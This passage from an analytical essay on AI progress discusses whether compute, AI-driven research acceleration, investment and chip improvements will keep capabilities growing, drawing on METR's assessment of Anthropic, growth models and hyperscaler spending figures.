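where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises 1%. Since the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that γ is constant. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve that of the horizon, so it would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

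They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, which the news site The Information reported in September 2025. In these projections, compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. AI would reach a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. If it had to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay would be seven years.

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings needed to reach them happen after it begins. If the doubling time is 14 months instead of seven, a milestone two doublings away arrives 14 months late, and one six doublings away arrives three and a half years late.

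To test whether γ is constant, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single value of γ fitted the 30 data points well, though they had inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. When they allowed γ to fall as compute grew, the delay to a one-week horizon rose from two years to seven, so the existence of a delay is more certain than its length.

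In the model, a change in compute growth affects AI ability immediately, but developers need time to learn to use new hardware, and they could make better use of their existing chips if they stopped adding more. A reader of *Slowdown After 2028* thought that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, progress would not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

The results depend most on the assumption that compute, not researchers' labour, limits the search for better algorithms. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. AI systems that do research could change the results much more. If they could find better algorithms without more compute for experiments, progress could speed up even while compute growth slowed. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility from the start.

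## The case that progress speeds up

In the first two views, people supply everything that drives AI progress. In the third, AI also contributes by doing part of the research.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes this process among its own staff. They first used chatbots to write short pieces of code, then used agents that could edit whole files, and now use agents that run code themselves and hand hours of work to other agents. If this continued far enough, it would lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

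AI could speed up research without setting off a runaway process. If it tripled researchers' productivity and the gains then stopped, progress would be faster but would not keep accelerating. Progress would keep accelerating if each improvement in AI sped up research again. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for acceleration that would sustain itself even if developers added no chips or staff.

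### The growth model

Economists have a standard equation for how research produces progress. Applied to AI, it is

growth rate of efficiency ∝ (research effort)^a × (efficiency)^(−b)

Efficiency here means algorithmic efficiency. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown has the same form, with compute for experiments in place of research effort. Its λ (how much extra effort helps) corresponds to a, and its β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) corresponds to b. The exponent a is usually less than 1, because people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If a is 0.6, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by about 50% (2^0.6 ≈ 1.5).

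As long as people do the research, effort grows only as fast as companies hire. If AI does it, a developer with a fixed number of chips can run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles. Effort then grows in step with efficiency, and the equation becomes

growth rate of efficiency ∝ (efficiency)^(a−b)

Each doubling of efficiency therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(a−b). The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

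| Doubling | Time if a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 | Time if a = 0.6 and b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Fifth | 6.9 months | 20.9 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 41.8 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

At a steady pace, ten doublings would take ten years. If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises 15% at each doubling. The equation then gives infinite efficiency after 7.7 years, so it must stop being accurate before that. If a is less than b, the growth rate falls 13% at each doubling. AI still does useful research, but the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the number of AI researchers.

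### What past research implies about a and b

Past data give the ratio a/b, but not a and b separately. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in effort must just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio then equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, both in doublings per year. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) estimated that efficiency has grown about 2.5x a year and research staff about 2.4x. These rates correspond to 1.33 and 1.24 doublings a year, a ratio of 1.07. He compared this with earlier estimates from several fields.

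| Basis of the estimate | Central value of a/b | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli's estimate | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models, the closest match to the systems in question, lies entirely above it. All the estimates come from research done mainly by people, so they are a guide to research done by AI only if extra AI labour helps about as much as extra human labour did.

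### Cheaper AI and stronger AI

The standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

His model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a unit of compute produces on tasks AI can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough.

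If AI only gets cheaper, the tasks that still need people limit how much research output can grow. With Tadepalli's central values, AI that could do half of all research tasks would raise research output at most sixfold, even if running it cost nothing. AI that could do 90% of tasks would raise it at most about 370-fold.

If AI gets more capable but needs just as much computing power to run, a company's chips limit how many AI researchers it can run. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000. It will never have more than the equivalent of 2,000 researchers, however many new tasks AI learns to do.

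Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he inferred that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that still needs people. He credited 46% of the horizon's growth to better software and the rest to compute. These estimates give capability a score of 3.45 on the same scale as a/b, where anything above 1 is fast enough, while efficiency scores 1.07. The cost of running AI is therefore more likely to be an obstacle than the range of tasks it can do.

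Both numbers are very uncertain. Tadepalli drew random values for his six inputs 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. The 60% figure also assumes that real research has the same mix of short and long tasks as METR's tests. The model may also be too cautious, because it gives little weight to AI that chooses research directions better than the best people do.

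### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks on the study. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic.

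METR concluded that Anthropic's models had probably improved on well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then. On METR's main measure, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

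METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet, by itself, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

Outsiders cannot check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check that either.

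If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out roughly how much. She is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment. Her estimate has three steps:

- Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. Since compute did not speed up, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before.
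- Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4x to 9x.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10x by now.

Anthropic staff have informally estimated their own speed-up at about 12x, close to Cotra's figure, but such reports are weak evidence. When Anthropic published an earlier staff survey, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked the company to explain what the questions were and how long people had spent answering them. METR (2026), reviewing Anthropic's February risk report, also gave its staff survey little weight because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

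Output is easier to count, and Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), also of METR, argued that if the quality of each line has not fallen, an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company reaches that threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

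In August 2026, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

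Anthropic changed its position in November in its S-1, the document a company files with American regulators before selling shares to the public. In the first version, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said that it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The filing is therefore evidence of what Anthropic expects, not a second measurement alongside METR's.

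### Evidence against a general speed-up

Another possible cause of Anthropic's acceleration is that it started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's page of comments begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it did by a similar factor in late 2025. If that explains the acceleration, METR measured Anthropic catching up with OpenAI rather than AI speeding up the whole field.

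METR's figures are consistent with this. The estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes all developers, and METR thought that causes other than AI probably played a part in late 2025. METR attributes only the more recent acceleration mainly to AI, and Anthropic redacted the evidence for that judgement.

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

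This weakens the inference from code to progress. If writing code were the main thing holding back AI research, DeepMind should have sped up as well. But DeepMind assessed itself, whereas METR was an outside evaluator, and the two used different indices.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of DeepMind's AI work, soon gave a different account. In an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026), he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have been describing work done after the October report, or using the term for any help AI gives researchers. The report is stronger evidence for the period it covers because it includes measurements.

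### Experiments need compute

The main objection to the feedback loop is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. Doubling the number of AI researchers does not double the number of experiments a company can run.

One model, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, makes software progress proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With ten times the labour and the same compute, progress would be only about 3.5 times as fast. This limit can be enough to stop an explosion. In the accelerating example above, a was 0.6 and b was 0.4. If labour accounts for only 55% of the effect of research effort and compute for experiments stays fixed, a falls to 0.33, which is below b, so progress slows down.

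Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, replied that Anthropic's experience already rules out the strongest form of the objection. If compute were a strict limit, extra labour would have made little difference. But progress roughly doubled while, by his account, only labour had sped up. He still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later. Some new algorithms may also work only at larger scales, so developers could not find them without larger training runs.

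His reply assumes that compute for experiments did not speed up too. Tadepalli (2026) disputes this in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and he argues that accounting for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. Under Greenblatt's exponents, labour would account for 55% of the joint effect if labour and compute rose in proportion, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

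METR's finding about training compute does not settle the dispute, because a company can run many more experiments without growing its training runs any faster. Even if Tadepalli is right, AI may be the reason Anthropic bought the extra chips. But the acceleration would then depend on a growing supply of chips, and software alone could not sustain it.

Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the feedback loop is too weak to keep accelerating it.

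### What would settle the matter

Anthropic could resolve much of the dispute over METR's 80% figure by publishing how fast its compute for experiments has grown. A more direct test would be to give research teams the same AI tools but different amounts of compute, and compare how much each team improves a model.

For the longer-term question, the most useful number to know is how fast AI is becoming cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance. Published estimates of efficiency growth range from about 1.1x to 3.2x a year. In Tadepalli's simulations, the slowest fifth of these rates never produced an explosion, while the fastest fifth did so 85% of the time. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

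The trend in scores will also provide evidence. If Anthropic has merely caught up with OpenAI, its scores should continue along a steeper but straight line. If AI is driving a feedback loop with *a* above *b*, the line should keep getting steeper, and this should also happen at DeepMind and OpenAI. But benchmarks may not show the difference clearly, because Anthropic's scores are already near the maximum. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

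The research organisation RAND regards AI speeding up AI research as the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies track this in a standard format, and that governments revise their longer timelines if AI automates more than half of AI research. They expect companies to hesitate, because a company that published such figures when others did not could help its competitors and attract regulators.

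## Whether investors and governments keep paying

Training compute has grown more because of rising budgets than because of better chips, so the trend cannot last unless spending keeps rising. In late 2026 spending was still rising, but the biggest spenders had begun to borrow heavily and their share prices had fallen.

### Four sums that are easy to confuse

Outside investors paid roughly $200 billion for stakes in private AI companies in 2025, over 75% more than in 2024, according to Crunchbase, which tracks such venture deals. A few deals dominate the total. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, Semafor reported.

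The hyperscalers' capital expenditure is much larger. In *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), Fitzgerald, a commentator who tallies it every quarter, found that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Not all of it was for AI. About a third of Amazon's share went to businesses other than its cloud division.

AI developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their compute. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter.

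The cost of training one model is the smallest of the four sums and the least certain. Training Grok 4, the largest known run, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps reaches 40% of that in training. The run therefore needed about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $700 million at $2 an hour. If training costs have kept growing 3.5x a year since that run, the largest run of December 2026 would cost about $4 billion.

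| Sum | Latest figure | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Venture investment in AI companies | About $200 billion (2025) | Over 75% a year |
| Capital expenditure of four hyperscalers | Over $210 billion (third quarter of 2026) | 84% a year |
| One developer's spending on compute | Nearly $10 billion (Anthropic, third quarter of 2026); about $50 billion (OpenAI's plan for 2026) | 4x a year; 3x a year |
| Training one model | About $0.7 billion (Grok 4, 2025) | 3.5x a year |

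Adding these sums together would count the same money several times. Anthropic can use a venture fund's investment to rent computing power from Amazon, which can then spend that money on its next data centre.

The sums also cannot keep growing at such different rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. After that, growth in their compute would depend largely on the hyperscalers' budgets.

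### What the hyperscalers plan to spend

Fitzgerald's record of the four companies' guidance to investors shows that all of them raised their plans for 2026 during the year. Where a company gave a range, the table uses the midpoint to calculate the rise.

| Company | Planned for 2026, as of October | Rise since January |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $20 billion |
| Google | $195–205 billion | $20 billion |
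| Meta | $135–145 billion | $15 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | Up to $30 billion (Fitzgerald estimated the January figure) |
| Total | $720–740 billion | Up to $85 billion |

Wall Street analysts' consensus forecast for the year's AI capital expenditure rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Microsoft cut its spending plan by $5 billion in October and blamed other companies for delivering capacity late.

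The four had spent over $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third. Part of this apparent plateau is an accounting effect, because Fitzgerald counts Amazon's finance leases (long leases that work much like purchases on credit), while Amazon's guidance covers only cash.

By October, the companies had given no spending totals for 2027, only phrases such as "increase significantly" and "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely. That would be a record, but annual growth would slow to 37%, from a trend of about 70%. When spending grows 70% a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.49x, the amount of compute bought each year grows 2.5x, which is how fast chip sales have been growing. With 37% spending growth, it would grow 2x.

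### Cash, bonds and suppliers' guarantees

Until recently the hyperscalers paid for their data centres from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before any investment. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that capital expenditure at these four companies and Oracle was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%, and projected that capital expenditure would exceed operating cash flow around the third quarter.

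The four companies' combined free cash flow almost certainly turned negative in the third quarter of 2026. By Fitzgerald's count, their total for the previous twelve months fell from $150.6 billion at the end of June to $62.4 billion at the end of September. The later total replaces the third quarter of 2025 with the third quarter of 2026, so free cash flow must have been about $88 billion lower in the newer quarter. The companies averaged $52 billion a quarter in the year to September 2025. If the third quarter of 2025 was typical of that year, free cash flow in the third quarter of 2026 was about minus $36 billion. Including Oracle would lower the total further, since its free cash flow was already negative by June on Epoch AI's trend lines. Some of the fall was temporary, because Google's minus $9.1 billion partly reflected a European fine and the cost of building up a stock of chips to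 sell.

Hyperscalers can report healthy profits while their free cash flow is negative, because they charge the cost of a data centre against profits over many years. Google spreads the cost of servers, which make up about 65% of its technical spending, over six years, and the cost of data centres over 7 to 40 years. If the data centre costs are spread over 20 years, $100 of technical spending reduces profit by about $13 in each of the first six years. Spending in 2026 will therefore reduce the hyperscalers' profits into the 2030s.

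They have turned to outside investors to fill the gap. By early June 2026 the same five companies had raised $255 billion from bonds and new shares, more than twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, raised $85 billion of equity, The Decoder reported. The companies also use financing that never appears in their capital expenditure. Meta, for example, is funding only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, and will lease them from 2028 and 2029.

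AI developers have shorter records than the hyperscalers, so their suppliers help them borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. The largest deal works as follows:

- A company created for the purpose borrows up to $34.5 billion and buys racks of Google's AI chips.
- Anthropic leases the racks for five years, and its payments cover the interest and repay the lenders.
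- If Anthropic stops paying, the chip company Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold. It then covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion.

Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on $24 billion of debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. At the higher rate, the $24 billion would cost another $660 million a year in interest. That figure overstates the value of Broadcom's support, because the lenders it protects are also first in line for repayment. Google gives similar support to $15.2 billion of loans for five data centres.

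AMD has agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which plans to buy up to 2 gigawatts of AMD's chips, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI Fight for Compute*.

Epoch AI concluded in August that financing was unlikely to limit the growth of compute in the near term, since lenders had arranged much of this money before Anthropic's revenue took off. But the guarantees move the risk to Broadcom and Google. If Anthropic could not pay its leases, demand for AI chips would probably be weak everywhere. Broadcom and Google would then have to honour those guarantees while their own sales fell, and the racks pledged as collateral would have lost much of their value.

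### Whether revenue keeps up

The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. It had tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) considers two explanations for this growth. Coding agents may have caused a temporary spurt, as ChatGPT did in 2023, or each new level of ability may open a new market.

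The autumn's figures slightly support the first reading. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, to $17 billion, after growing 144% in the second. Growth of 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year. But Anthropic had reportedly reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July, and $17 billion a quarter is an annual rate of $68 billion, so most of the increase seems to have come before August. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) concluded that the company barely grew between July and September. OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026).

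Anthropic's costs rose faster than its sales. Compute took about half of its revenue in the second quarter and 58% in the third. Around $5 billion of the bill was for short-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), which Anthropic says cost significantly more than multi-year deals for compute. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, though it would have stayed in profit without a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Lower prices and contract discounts also reduced revenue by about $600 million.

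Anthropic has also promised to spend $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that about $448 billion of that falls before the end of 2030, or roughly $105 billion a year. If compute kept taking 58% of revenue, Anthropic would need average revenue of about $180 billion a year to pay for it. Steady growth of 50% a year from today's level would be enough. That is far slower than any growth the company has reported, but few companies of its size have ever managed it. Most of Anthropic's customers also pay by use and can leave at any time, while Anthropic would find it harder to get out of its own contracts.

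OpenAI is less able to fund its spending from revenue. Its planned compute spending for 2026 roughly equals its annualized revenue. In the third quarter it took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). Outside money therefore covered more than half of its costs.

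You and Bye cite an estimate that all generative AI earns close to $200 billion a year, compared with the roughly $730 billion that four companies are investing in 2026. At $13 a year for every $100 invested, that investment costs about $95 billion a year, or about half of the revenue. But each further year of investment adds to the annual cost. Three years at the 2026 level would cost about $285 billion a year before paying for electricity or staff, so revenue has to keep growing even if investment does not.

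### The share falls of autumn 2026

Investors began to react badly to heavy spending in late October. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day, its largest one-day fall ever, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Amazon's shares fell about 7%, while Microsoft's rose about 4% (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

A broader fall followed on 5 November, two days after American voters "overwhelmingly rejected data centers", as Oreskovic (2026) put it in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*. The S&P 500 lost 4.4% (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). The technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 5.5%, which left it nearly 12% below its record of 6 October (The Straits Times, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). On 4 December, the Nasdaq was slightly lower still (Xinhua, *U.S.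 stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...*, December 2026).

Investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, and they worried about financing and returns. The bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put about 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026).

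A lower share price matters most to companies that need to raise more cash, because it takes away none of the cash they already have. For those companies, the bond market is a better guide to whether they can raise it. Shares in CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out, fell 12% that day, and the price of insuring its debt against default reached a record. That counts against Epoch AI's confidence in August, at least for borrowers without a backer like Broadcom.

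The Bank of England also warned about AI financing on 26 November, when its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called it "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank expects the hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). It puts the hyperscalers' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion, as EconoTimes reported in *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That figure includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt, so it measures how far trouble could spread rather than forecasting losses.

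The companies reply that they cannot build fast enough. "We still have demand that exceeds supply," Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said in October, when revenue at Azure, the company's cloud business, was growing 48% a year. Prices are better evidence of a shortage than executives' statements, since a glut would have pushed them down. Epoch AI noted in May that the hourly rent for an AI chip had risen about 30% in 2026, and Anthropic was still paying extra for short-term compute in the third quarter.

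But much of this demand comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers that spend investors' and lenders' money, so high chip rents do not prove that these users could pay without new funding.

### Public money

Governments could not replace private investment on this scale. The White House report *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) put US government spending on unclassified AI research at about $1.2 billion that year. McKinsey later estimated that large technology companies had spent $20–30 billion on AI in 2016, 17 to 25 times the government figure. By 2025 the federal government was spending roughly $3 billion a year on civilian AI research. The four hyperscalers plan capital expenditure of about 240 times that amount for 2026.

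The two ratios are not exactly comparable, because McKinsey's figure covers research, deployment and acquisitions, whereas capital expenditure covers buildings and equipment, some of it unrelated to AI. But a tenfold change is too large to be explained by different definitions alone. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators called for $32 billion a year of non-defence funding, which would only restore the ratio to its 2016 level.

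The Chinese state pays for a much larger share of its country's build-out. Bank of America analysts forecast that China's AI capital expenditure would reach 600–700 billion yuan in 2025, with the government providing up to 400 billion ($56 billion). China's six leading developers together earn only about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If private investors pulled back, the build-out would therefore suffer more in the United States, while China's spending depends more on what its government can afford.

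The European Union plans seven large computing centres, which it calls gigafactories, for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). Google alone spent more than that in the third quarter.

Gulf states act as investors. Abu Dhabi's fund MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and in 2025 it joined the asset manager BlackRock and others in a $40 billion deal for the data-centre company Aligned. Most tallies would count such money as private, so public and private funding are less distinct than the American ratio suggests.

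For now, American governments can affect the build-out more through permits than through budgets. UBS estimates that construction pauses could reduce a year's new capacity by 30%, far more than federal research money could replace.

### What a fall in funding would do

Less money would slow AI progress gradually, because the chips that companies already own would keep working. Epoch AI expects no sudden "wall" if spending stops growing, since companies would still add chips, each generation better than the last, and researchers could continue to train new models.

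A simple calculation shows how gradual the change would be. It assumes that spending on chips has grown 70% a year, performance per dollar improves 49% a year, and no chips wear out. The world's total compute then depends on how much companies spend on chips from 2027.

| Spending on chips from 2027 | Growth of total compute in 2027 | Growth in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising 70% a year | 2.5x | 2.5x |
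| Rises 37% a year | 2.2x | 2.1x |
| Stays at the 2026 level | 1.9x | 1.6x |
| Halves, then stays level | 1.5x | 1.5x |

Even after a halving, total compute would grow by about 50% a year. But growth in the leading developers' compute could slow far more, since it has outpaced the total only because investors let them take a rising share of it.

The slowdown would also be delayed. At the end of September Google had $924 billion of purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for 2026, and it cannot cancel all of them. Most of the data centres due in 2027 are already under construction. Cancelling projects now would reduce capacity mainly in 2028, and AI's abilities would fall behind the trend later still.

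A developer that ran out of money would be an exception. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, it would have to cut costs within months, probably by reducing training and experiments rather than the services customers pay for. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, enough to cover eight quarters of operating expenses with no revenue. It could even gain from a rival's collapse, because compute would become cheaper to rent. A crash might therefore change which company leads without slowing improvement in the best models much.

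A loss of funding would appear first in prices, as lenders charged more interest on debt without a supplier's guarantee and the hourly rent for AI chips fell. The four hyperscalers' spending guidance for 2027 will be stronger evidence once it includes figures. Combined spending of about $1.24 trillion would keep growth at 70%, while $730 billion would mean no growth. Among the developers, the figure to follow is Anthropic's quarterly revenue, which has to rise by about 11% a quarter to grow 50% a year. Chip sales would fall later, because buyers order well before delivery.

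## Whether chips keep getting better

In a footnote to their 2017 study, Allen and Chan called computing performance the most vulnerable of their four drivers of AI progress. For decades, chip makers had doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, but shrinking transistors further was taking longer and longer. Allen and Chan expected chips designed for AI to help.

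Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues found in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that the performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips has doubled every 1.4 years since 2007, faster than Moore's law alone would explain. But chip makers can't repeat some of the improvements behind this growth.

### What makes a chip faster

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and others first built to draw computer graphics. Running a neural network is mostly multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers, and a GPU can do many of these multiplications at once.

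Smaller transistors let a maker fit more circuits into the same area and use less energy for each operation. This still improves chips, but slowly. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has 80 billion transistors. Its Blackwell chip, from 2024, consists of two pieces of silicon with 104 billion each, only 30% more per piece. Nvidia joined two pieces because a single one was already about as large as the machines that print circuits can make. Using two pieces doubles the number of circuits, but also the amount of silicon the buyer pays for.

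Specialised circuits for matrix calculations brought a larger gain. An ordinary GPU core does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. In 2017 Nvidia added Tensor Cores, the first of which each did 64 multiplications and 64 additions per cycle. Later versions handle larger matrices, but the switch from general to specialised circuits can happen only once. Nvidia has also cut back on circuits that AI rarely needs. The 64-bit performance of its best chips, which matters for scientific simulations, peaked with the H100 and has fallen since.

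Chips also run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. Halving the number of bits (binary digits) in each number usually doubles the speed, because the circuits are smaller and the memory can deliver twice as many numbers per second. Nvidia's chips moved from 32 bits to 16 in 2016, and later to 8 and 4, which together make them about eight times as fast. However, only two more halvings are possible, and they would reduce the number of values each number can take from 16 to two. Training gains less from lower precision than inference does, because many adjustments to a model's weights are too small to register in so few bits.

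Memory limits performance too, since a chip cannot calculate faster than its memory delivers numbers. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory. According to the investment firm Wing's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, the better memory alone lets the H200 produce up to 1.9 times as much output as the H100 from a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Memory can keep improving, but it has improved much more slowly than calculation speed.

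Fast links let many chips work as one. Llama 3.1 405B needs about 1,050 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits, but a group of eight H100s has 640. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 rack links 72 GPUs, while its B300 HGX server links eight of the same generation. *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that each GPU in the rack can do about 1.9 times as much inference as one in the server. Makers can enlarge the groups again, but another ninefold increase would mean linking about 650 GPUs.

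### Nvidia's record since 2007

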